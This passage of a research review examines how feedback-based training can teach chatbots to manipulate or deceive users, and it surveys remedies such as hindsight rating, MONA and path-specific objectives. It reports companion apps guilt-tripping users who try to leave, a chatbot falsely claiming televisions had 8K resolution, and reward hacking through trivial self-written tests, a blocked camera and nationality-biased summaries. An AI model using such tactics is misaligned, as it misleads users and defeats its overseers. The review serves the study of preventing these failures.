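The researchers then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people detected no benefit from its training, even though its reward had risen. The assistant trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

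Giving the role-players personalities, such as impatience, helped on a benchmark built from real conversations but didn't close the gap. A larger role-playing model made little difference, whereas a larger WildChat simulator produced a better assistant. Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. Assistants trained with role-players did much worse with the WildChat simulator, but the one trained with the WildChat simulator did well with role-players. Developers could use this test as a cheap check for overfitting before recruiting people.

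These results suggest that the tricks a model learns from simulated users may not work on people. A model trained on real users doesn't have this problem, because any trick it learns has already worked on some of them. Experiments with simulated users may therefore incorrectly predict which forms of manipulation will appear, while still correctly showing that training creates an incentive to manipulate.

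Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, went further and trained simulators to pass for particular people. The simulator reads some of a person's past messages and writes her next one. A judge model compares it with what she really wrote and gives a score s from 1, if the real message is clearly the human one, to 7, if the simulated message is. The reward is

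(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes any incentive for simulators to seem more human than the real person. The researchers added it after early simulators learned to exploit the judge this way.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. In chat conversations, people chose the simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only to imitate. For Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% may mean that the simulator writes what people expect a person to write.

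Nobody has yet reported training an assistant with this simulator. A simulator that passes for human in ordinary conversations may still not react to manipulation as a person would. The chat data comes from the PRISM project, in which people talked to ordinary assistants, so it probably contains few examples of people responding to a frightening hint or a lie tailored to them. A model that learned to manipulate users would create situations where the simulator has little to imitate.

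### When a companion won't say goodbye

Experiments on people can settle whether people reward manipulation, which better simulators can't do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what chatbots say when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first tested six companion apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a goodbye. Two of them checked whether the chatbot's reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. It did in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5% on Chai, and none on Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation. The average for the other five apps was 37.4%.

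The audit doesn't show what caused these replies. Reward for longer chats is an obvious possible cause, but instructions, characters or training on fiction could also produce them. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though, in 2023, it was selecting replies by whether users would continue. The simulated users may also have affected the rates, since GPT-4o is unusually chatty and friendly when it plays a user.

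The researchers then measured the effect on 1,161 people. Each chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. They could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a plain one, and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The first two columns of figures are averages from the live chats, and the last is on a scale from 0 to 100:

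| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for her | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer. The researchers describe the largest increase as 14-fold. The ratio is so high because hardly anyone wrote again after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people for 82 more seconds and between three and four more messages.

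The hint kept people longer by making them curious. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time. The other tactics made people angry, and anger led them to write more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed to be polite, including one who told the chatbot that it had "been more than enough."

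A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after either five or fifteen minutes of chat. It worked equally well at either point, so this tactic doesn't need a long relationship.

De Freitas and colleagues wrote the replies into the chat and didn't train a model on people's reactions. Their results show which of these replies a reward would reinforce if a model happened to try them. A reward for continued conversation would favour all five tactics, even if it counted only the next message, but a reward based on how much users liked the reply might favour none of them.

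This points to a bias in experiments where simulated users only give ratings. People can reward a tactic by reacting to it, whether or not they approve, so ratings will understate the incentive to manipulate in products that optimize engagement. The live experiments are biased in the other direction, because participants had to say goodbye when instructed, and someone with a real reason to leave, such as a train to catch, would be harder to keep in the conversation.

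### Selecting replies that change minds

The largest trials of AI persuasion rewarded influence directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns.

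The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations, all with real people, to train a reward model that predicts from the conversation so far how far a person's opinion will move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This is selection rather than reinforcement learning, but the score includes the reply's expected effect on an opinion the user reports later, so the chatbot's behavior is close to what a multi-turn reward for persuasion would teach.

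In open Llama models, selecting replies this way moved opinions a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points in models that companies had already trained heavily, perhaps because their candidate replies differed less. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

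The selected replies contained more factual claims, and those claims persuaded people. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate. Across all conditions, the effect averaged 9.4 points, and an average of 16.0% of claims were inaccurate.

In the persuasion trials, false claims seem to have been a side effect of rewarding the model for changing minds. The reward favoured making many claims, and accuracy fell as their number rose. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, by contrast, the model got the high rating by lying.

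A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the first experiment retained 36–42% of the change. Conversations were also 41–52% more persuasive than a single written message. Simulated users whose preferences are fixed in advance can't show such changes, so experiments with them understate what a model could gain by persuading someone over several turns.

The trial results also may not carry over to models trained on user feedback. The chatbots were instructed to persuade, whereas a model trained on user feedback would have to discover that changing someone's mind increases its reward. Participants were also paid, and people outside a study may not sit through a conversation full of political facts, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider one of the main limits on such persuasion in practice.

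Giving the chatbot a participant's initial views or personal details, or training it on such data, made it only slightly more persuasive, by 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. This is evidence against the idea that profiles make models much more persuasive with most people. It is weaker evidence against a large effect on a small vulnerable group. If a profile added 20 points to the effect on 2% of people and nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.4 points.

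## The case for feedback over a longer period

*Position*, a paper by Ashton Anderson, Harsh Kumar, Louis Tay and Karina Vold, argues that the problem lies with short horizons rather than long ones, because a reply that pleases the user now earns its reward before its harm appears. Long horizons can also look dangerous, because they can reward a model for changing what a user says later.

### Comfort now and regret later

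The paper's example is a user who keeps asking about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. The model tells her that the other person is probably just busy. This answer is fine once, but repeated over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies never penalize the delay. A good therapist, by contrast, earns trust partly by questioning a client's account.

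The four researchers would keep immediate ratings for some tasks, since people can judge a summary or a piece of code on the spot. For personal advice, they want companies to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that is trained and tested for its long-term effects. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule its objections.

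They suggest several training signals. The easiest to obtain scores each reply for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. The hardest to obtain compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as whether the user later regretted what she did. Between these in difficulty, a model could predict the outcome from an unfinished conversation, and training could use changes in that prediction to reward each reply.

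For this last signal, they point to a technique called potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome in state s, the reply at turn t earns an extra

γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

When training discounts these extra rewards and adds them up over the conversation, the intermediate predictions cancel. With Φ set to zero at the end, only the prediction at the start remains, and no reply can change it. The model gets earlier feedback, but the best policy stays the same. In single-turn training the predictions don't cancel, so the model would earn reward for raising the next prediction, whether or not that prediction is accurate. Developers must still decide which outcome to predict.

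*Position* makes an argument but reports no training experiment. It cites work by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. That is a good reason to measure more than approval, but it doesn't show that a short training horizon caused the problem. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar case and groups the possible long-term harms under cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being, and agency and identity.

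Some experimental evidence suggests that using AI can harm relationships. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness, and the difference persisted two weeks after people started using AI again. Most participants (84.4%) used AI mainly for productivity, not companionship. During the break, they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

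A user rating a helpful reply has little reason to mark it down because it replaced a chat with a colleague. The experiment therefore suggests a downside that even sincere, well-informed ratings of each reply would miss, though it didn't compare ways of training a model and the statistical evidence is only moderate (p = 0.03 during the break and 0.02 afterwards).

### Rating advice after the purchase

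Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of letting raters learn the outcome before they judge the chatbot. Their main setting is an online shop. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot sees a full table of features, but the user has to ask about them.

Llama-3.1-70B simulated a user who talked to the chatbot, made a choice, and compared two such conversations to say which service was better. Two versions of the chatbot each learned from 10,000 comparisons. For one version, the simulated user made the comparisons immediately after choosing. For the other, it first saw simulated consequences of the choice, such as whether the new television had 8K resolution.

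The researchers measured true benefit separately from satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,500 when a $1,000 television would have done scores 0.67. Satisfaction also runs from −1 to 1 after rescaling. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with two training algorithms:

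| Algorithm | When the rater judges | Satisfaction | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Proximal policy optimization | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Proximal policy optimization | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate ratings with proximal policy optimization produced satisfaction close to the maximum, but the average benefit was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated users bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

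Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement, and could return it. Participants also gave a second rating:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
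| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

A person who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can make her prediction more favorable by lying. Simulating the outcome removes this incentive if the simulation doesn't treat the chatbot's claims as evidence about the product. The simulation may still be wrong, but the chatbot can't increase its reward by causing the errors. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, the simulations were less accurate, but true benefit still reached 0.12 with proximal policy optimization.

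The researchers also calculated how much of the future a rater needs to see. If she sees N further steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values that one step can have for the user, and γ discounts her later experiences, not the model's later rewards. With γ = 0.9 and values from 0 to 1, the total can't exceed 10, and the bound is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.13 after 40. The proof assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed, which is reasonable if she needs an 8K television but less so if she wants advice about her marriage.

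These experiments are good evidence that waiting for the outcome can stop a model from learning to lie about facts that the user will eventually discover. They are less informative about personal advice, where the user's later judgement may depend on what the model said.

### What the rater sees and what the reply earns

"A longer horizon" can mean that the rater sees more of what happened before scoring a reply. It can also mean that the reply gets credit for more of the scores that come later. A developer can change either one without the other:

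| | Credit for the reply's own score | Credit for later scores too |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater judges immediately** | Kirk and colleagues trained Llama on people's immediate ratings of single replies | Baldo and colleagues averaged the scores of up to four counselling replies |
| **Rater sees the consequences** | Liang and colleagues had the rater judge the advice after the purchase | *Position* proposes comparing whole conversations by later regret |

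Giving a reply more credit doesn't help if every rating comes too early. Suppose the user with the romantic problem talks to the model ten times, and each time would rate comfort 8 and candour 6. Adding up the ratings over ten turns only increases comfort's mistaken lead from 2 points to 20.

Letting the user see more before rating a reply can correct the mistake even in single-turn training. If she waits a month before rating each reply, she might give a comforting reply a 3 and a candid one a 7. Each reply still gets credit only for its own score.

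But delaying the rating also weakens the protection that single-turn training offers against influence. Let o stand for everything that happens between the reply and the rating. The average reward is then

r̄(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a) · f(s, a, o)

where f turns the reply and its consequences into a score. This is the formula for a next-message reward with a longer stretch of the future in place of the next message. If o includes changes in what the user believes or wants, the reply gets credit for causing them, even with γ = 0. The televisions avoid this problem because nothing the chatbot says can change their resolution.

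### OpenAI's promise of long-term satisfaction

After the GPT-4o incident of April 2025, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and admitted that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI said that by August 2025 it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It had also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI said it cared less about how long users spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it considered a sign of usefulness.

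OpenAI later made other commitments. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists emotional reliance on AI as one of three areas of safety work for a model update. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that the company doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published rules for model behaviour, which include a commitment to optimize replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

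Commercial pressure also continued. That December, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had contributed to the GPT-4o problem. Altman reportedly thought the company had dealt with the worst effects. Training on such signals had also increased daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

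OpenAI's commitments are more specific about what it won't optimize than about what it will. They leave open how long after a conversation the company measures satisfaction, and how much weight the result has in training. "Long-term satisfaction" could mean the user's considered judgement a month later, or just that the user keeps coming back. A return visit is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, but it can also be a sign of dependence, as on the companion app Chai.

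### A dependent user who stays satisfied

Suppose a new manager asks a chatbot how to handle a disagreement in her team. The chatbot can make the decision for her or help her work it out herself. She rates the first option higher because it is quicker. She then brings every difficult decision to the chatbot, which decides for her each time, and she rates its help again after three months.

In one version of the story, her own manager asks her to explain a decision and she can't. She realizes that she has learned little and wishes the chatbot had made her think. In the other, nothing forces her to notice. She now finds it unpleasant to decide anything alone and is grateful that she doesn't have to. With invented ratings out of 10:

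| What the chatbot does | Immediately | After three months, if she notices the cost | After three months, if she is dependent and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides for her | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Helps her decide | 7 | 8 | 8 |

She loses the same skill in both stories, but the delayed rating corrects the harm in the first and hides it in the second. It works only if she can see the loss and the chatbot's help hasn't changed the standards she judges it by. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in real conversations with Claude, where users who had adopted false beliefs kept giving favourable ratings.

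Adding up rewards over time can strengthen the incentive to make users dependent. Suppose a user who is content to let the chatbot decide for her returns 60 times in three months and gives a 9 each time, while a user who has learned to decide for herself returns 15 times and gives an 8. The totals are 540 and 120. Most of that gap comes from the number of visits, so encouraging dependence would earn a higher total reward even if both users gave the same ratings. Averaging the ratings would reduce the gap to one point, but would still favour the chatbot that decides for the user.

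Frequent use is at best an ambiguous sign of benefit. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* describes two studies in which heavy ChatGPT use correlated with loneliness, emotional dependence and less social contact. The concern was mostly about the 10% of people who spent the most time with it. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but either way, a developer who rewards return visits would count many of these users as its greatest successes.

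Delayed surveys also miss people who have left. If 20 of 100 users regret the advice and stop using the product, the company may hear only from the other 80. If those 80 rate the advice 8 on average, the survey result is 8, but it would be 6.8 if the 20 who left had each given a 2.

A developer could catch the contented user's problem by measuring something other than her satisfaction. For example, she might say at the start that she wants to become a better manager, and three months later try making a few decisions without the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' experiment similarly detected the effect on loneliness, which a user's rating of a reply can't reveal.

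Such follow-ups are expensive and intrusive, and *Position* accepts that they should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as good. The new manager may be happy to hand over some decisions, as people do with their tax returns. A test of whether she can cope alone would record that as harm.

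## Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Single-turn training gives a clarifying question no credit for the better answer it leads to. Basing the reward on the eventual outcome can restore that credit, but it can also reward a model for changing the user. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", to get some foresight without this problem. Each action gets credit only for its own score, but the score includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or another language model, and must make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to.

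### Forecasts in place of later rewards

Ordinary multi-turn training favours the reply a that, in state s, has the highest value of

r(s, a) + expected rewards at later turns

MONA replaces the second term and favours the reply with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval.

In the football example, the direct answer earned 0.7 and then 0.5, while the clarifying question earned 0.6 and then 0.9. If a judge's approval correctly forecasts the second reward, the clarifying question wins by 1.5 to 1.2, as in two-turn training. The frightening reply about the mole had the same rewards as the clarifying question, but a judge who sees no medical reason to frighten the user might give it an approval score of only 0.1. Its total would then be 0.7, against 1.2 for the reassuring reply. Approval can separate two cases with identical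 rewards, as long as the judge considers whether the reply helps the user and not just how the user will rate the conversation later.

Ordinary single-turn RLHF is already close to this, because annotators usually score a reply without seeing what followed. MONA deliberately makes a forecast of what will follow part of the score.

### What the model has an incentive to control

The theoretical case for MONA uses a test from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X when influencing X is a way to get reward. To test for this, suppose the agent could choose its effect on X separately from all its other effects. It has the incentive if that choice would change the reward it expects.

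A causal influence diagram shows where such incentives can arise. It has a node for the agent's action, one for each state of the world and one for each reward, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its action to that variable and from that variable to a reward the agent is optimizing.

In the diagram for ordinary training, an arrow runs from the action to the state it produces, and each state in the episode has arrows to the next state and to its own reward. Since all these rewards count, the agent can have an incentive to control every later state and reward. The MONA diagram has the same chain of states, but only the immediate reward and the approval count, and both depend on the first state after the action. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent can have an incentive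 to control that state and those two scores, but not later states or rewards.

For a chat, the first state has to be the conversation with the new reply added, before the user answers. The user's mood three messages later then cannot affect the reward.

The theorem rules out an incentive, but harmful side effects remain possible, as in any single-turn training. A reply can set up a later reward hack by accident if the first step of the hack happens to score well by itself. The model can also learn to make a bad reply look promising to the judge.

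### Trivial tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each with the same rewards. Ordinary training also used the program's reward to reinforce the tests, while MONA reinforced the tests using only their own score.

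After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it checked only that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back in the same order, and its program returned whatever list it received. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary model earned more of the measured reward but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

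The researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They believe this affected what it tried during training. The experiment still isolates the effect of credit well, since the two methods differed only in whether the second reward counted toward the first step.

A chatbot could lower a user's standards in a similar way. If its first reply persuades her that no good hotel in Lisbon costs under $300 a night, she may give a high rating when it later suggests a mediocre one at $280. Multi-turn training would credit the first reply for that rating, but MONA wouldn't.

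The second experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, so an agent that left the camera unblocked could score only once. The agent could earn nearly 2 points by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

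Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data that the original team released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour. When they let the agent optimize over more steps, it hacked the reward more often. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though at some horizons it still performed well without hacking.

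The approval in these runs came from a policy that already did the task as intended. It measured how well that policy would do from each position. The results are therefore strong evidence that short-sighted training can follow good approval, but they don't show that a real overseer could provide such approval.

Heath tried a more realistic overseer made of two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack anything, as Heath points out, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

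### When approval depends on what happened

Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking can return if approval depends on outcomes. In their test task, a model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the summary alone. The researchers wanted the model to ignore nationality, but they built the answer key so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

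When the approval came from a language model that checked the summary for mentions of nationality, MONA produced decisions that didn't depend on nationality. The researchers then had a frozen model read each summary and make a decision, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval instead. The model in training learned to describe applicants of one nationality more favourably, which swayed the frozen model's decisions.

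Training still rewarded each summary with a single score, so it remained short-sighted in form. But the score now included the summary's effect on a reader. Training could therefore reinforce wording that raised the score through its effect on this reader, even if no overseer had foreseen that wording or would have approved of it.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The second column applies them to a chat:

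| Source of approval | In a chat |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | A judge considers whether the reply would help if she took over the conversation |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | A judge estimates how much the reply will help the user, without seeing her answer |
| A stronger predictor makes the forecast | A model trained on past chats predicts how this one will turn out |
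| The overseer acts out the rest in a simulator | The judge continues the chat with a simulated user |
| The AI acts out the rest in a simulator | The policy continues the chat with a simulated user |
| The overseer waits for the real outcome | The score depends on what the real user does |

The researchers expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. The last one simply recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

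By this classification, the look-ahead scores in CollabLLM and *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) depend on simulated outcomes. The second method scores a reply by its estimated effect on the simulated user's future states. It worked best when it looked two steps ahead, because longer simulations added noise. Both methods can reward a reply for influencing the simulated user.

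A next-message reward belongs in the last row, even though it requires waiting for only one message, and a judge who forecasts the user's reaction belongs in the second row. The judge's score averages over her estimated probabilities of what the user will write, P̂(u′ | s, a), while a next-message reward averages over the real probabilities, P(u′ | s, a).

Suppose some opening phrase raises the share of users who say thanks from 40% to 70%, for reasons nobody has noticed. If thanks earn 1 point and anything else earns 0, the next-message reward favours the phrase by 0.3 points on average. A judge who expects 40% of users to say thanks with or without the phrase gives it no advantage, so she avoids rewarding the tactic without having to detect it.

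If the judge scores only how pleased the user will be, forecasting does not protect against tactics the judge foresees, such as telling the user that she is brave. Repeatedly retraining an AI judge on users' reactions to the latest model would undo the protection against tactics it doesn't foresee, because P̂ would move towards P.

The drawback is that the judge may be wrong about the future. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, raters who saw whether the television had the promised feature taught the chatbot to be more honest than raters who had to guess. Farquhar and colleagues argue that using forecasts and tackling sycophancy by other means will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities. In the shopping case, an overseer using forecasts could still catch the lie by checking the product table before scoring the reply.

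### Limits and costs of MONA

Like other single-turn training, MONA cannot remove sycophancy from single replies, or the habits that Baldo and colleagues found in single-turn counselling. Its protection also depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and give a turn of dialogue as a natural example. A turn may be small enough when it is a short reply about a resignation letter, but a coding agent's turn can include hundreds of tool calls, enough to carry out a long plan, so the developer would need to score smaller pieces of the work.

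MONA may also make a model less capable, because it can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. The researchers give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty learning that move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, MONA would find the best policy for the whole task. If the overseer instead forecast how well an expert would do from each point, MONA would do at least as well as the expert.

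How much a chat model loses under MONA depends on how well judges can forecast a conversation. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) gives some idea of what a model can lose without any foresight. It simulated five-turn conversations with users such as a child and an expert. Satisfaction was highest when a second policy used ratings of whole conversations to learn how to balance helpfulness and harmlessness for each kind of user. Optimizing each reply separately could make the conversation worse. The experiment didn't include an overseer's forecasts, so it can't show how much of the loss MONA would recover.

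No published experiment appears to have tested MONA in dialogue, and Heath's gridworld study seems to be the only follow-up that reused the original environment. The theorem and the test-writing experiment suggest that MONA would prevent training from rewarding slow manipulation of a user. It is unknown whether human judges could forecast well enough to keep a chatbot trained this way useful.

In 2025 the MONA team did not recommend the method for the systems available at the time. They thought the risks were still limited and that developers should first improve their monitoring for reward hacking. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

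### Removing only the influence through the user

MONA gives a reply no credit for later rewards, even those it earned legitimately. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more selective method. It keeps credit for later rewards except where the agent influences them through the "delicate state", a part of the world that deliberate action can easily harm and for which designers can't easily write a good reward. One of the paper's examples is people's political beliefs.

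Let Z(a) be the course that the delicate state takes after action a, and let ā be some harmless default action. Ordinary training scores an action by its total reward U, which depends partly on Z(a):

U(a, Z(a))

The path-specific objective uses

U(a, Z(ā))

so the rest of the world responds to the real action, while the delicate state develops as if the agent had taken the default one.

In the two-turn chat about the mole, the delicate state could be the user's fear and the default could be the reassuring reply. After the frightening reply, the model's second answer earns 0.9 because it relieves her fear. The path-specific objective instead counts how she would rate that answer if she were only as worried as the reassuring reply would have left her. Suppose that rating is 0.5. If the first ratings stay the same, the totals are:

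| Training | Football: direct answer | Football: clarifying question | Mole: reassuring reply | Mole: frightening reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Two-turn | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Two-turn, path-specific | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The clarifying question still scores higher because its later reward comes from the model learning which sport the user meant, not from changing how she feels. The frightening reply no longer gets the 0.4 points that came from her fear.

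To calculate that last total, the developer has to estimate three things:

1. how worried she would have been after the reassuring reply
2. what she would write after reading the frightening reply, if she were only that worried
3. how she would then rate the model's second answer

Nobody can observe the second of these, because a person can't read the hint that her mole may be serious and also have the state of mind of someone who hasn't read it. The paper points out that experiments can't identify the path-specific effects it needs beyond a single time step, so developers would have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions.

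A language model could play the user, but its prompt would contain the frightening reply, so it might well write a worried message even if instructed to stay calm. If the software treated that message as an ordinary part of the conversation, her fear would still affect the later reward through it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the general point that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable can stand in for it.

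The developer also has to decide how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing it as it is now. Freezing is the simplest, but it can hold people to views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns to satisfy a user's initial preferences. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Using the preferences he would naturally have developed avoids some of this, but gives the chatbot no credit for helping him develop better ones.

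Training data can reintroduce influence on users, as an earlier proposal for recommender systems shows. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. They warned that the predictions must exclude any change in the user's opinions caused by earlier posts, for example by learning how people respond to each post on its own. In practice, developers often train such a model on past clicks from people whom recommendations have already influenced. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that the system's choices would then still adapt to how recommendations change people. On one plausible interpretation, this means the system is still influencing them in a goal-directed way.

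Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, treating readers' interests as delicate. They ran 100 repetitions with each of the three ways of estimating how those interests would naturally develop. All three slowed the change in interests compared with unrestricted selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Readers' loyalty to the site, which the researchers had not protected, changed about as much as before. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change in the end.

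People's interests still changed under every method, and even under random recommendations. Removing the incentive protects people only if unintended effects are mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. The researchers think political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear arguments from many sides. Someone in a mental-health crisis who talks mostly to a chatbot may be much easier to harm by accident.

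Someone also has to choose what counts as delicate, which the researchers describe as a complicated ethical decision. If a user's beliefs count as delicate, a tutor gets no credit for later success that comes from correcting a misconception. If only her fear counts, the model could still mislead her without frightening her. And if the mole does look dangerous, a warning would get no credit for frightening her into seeing a doctor.
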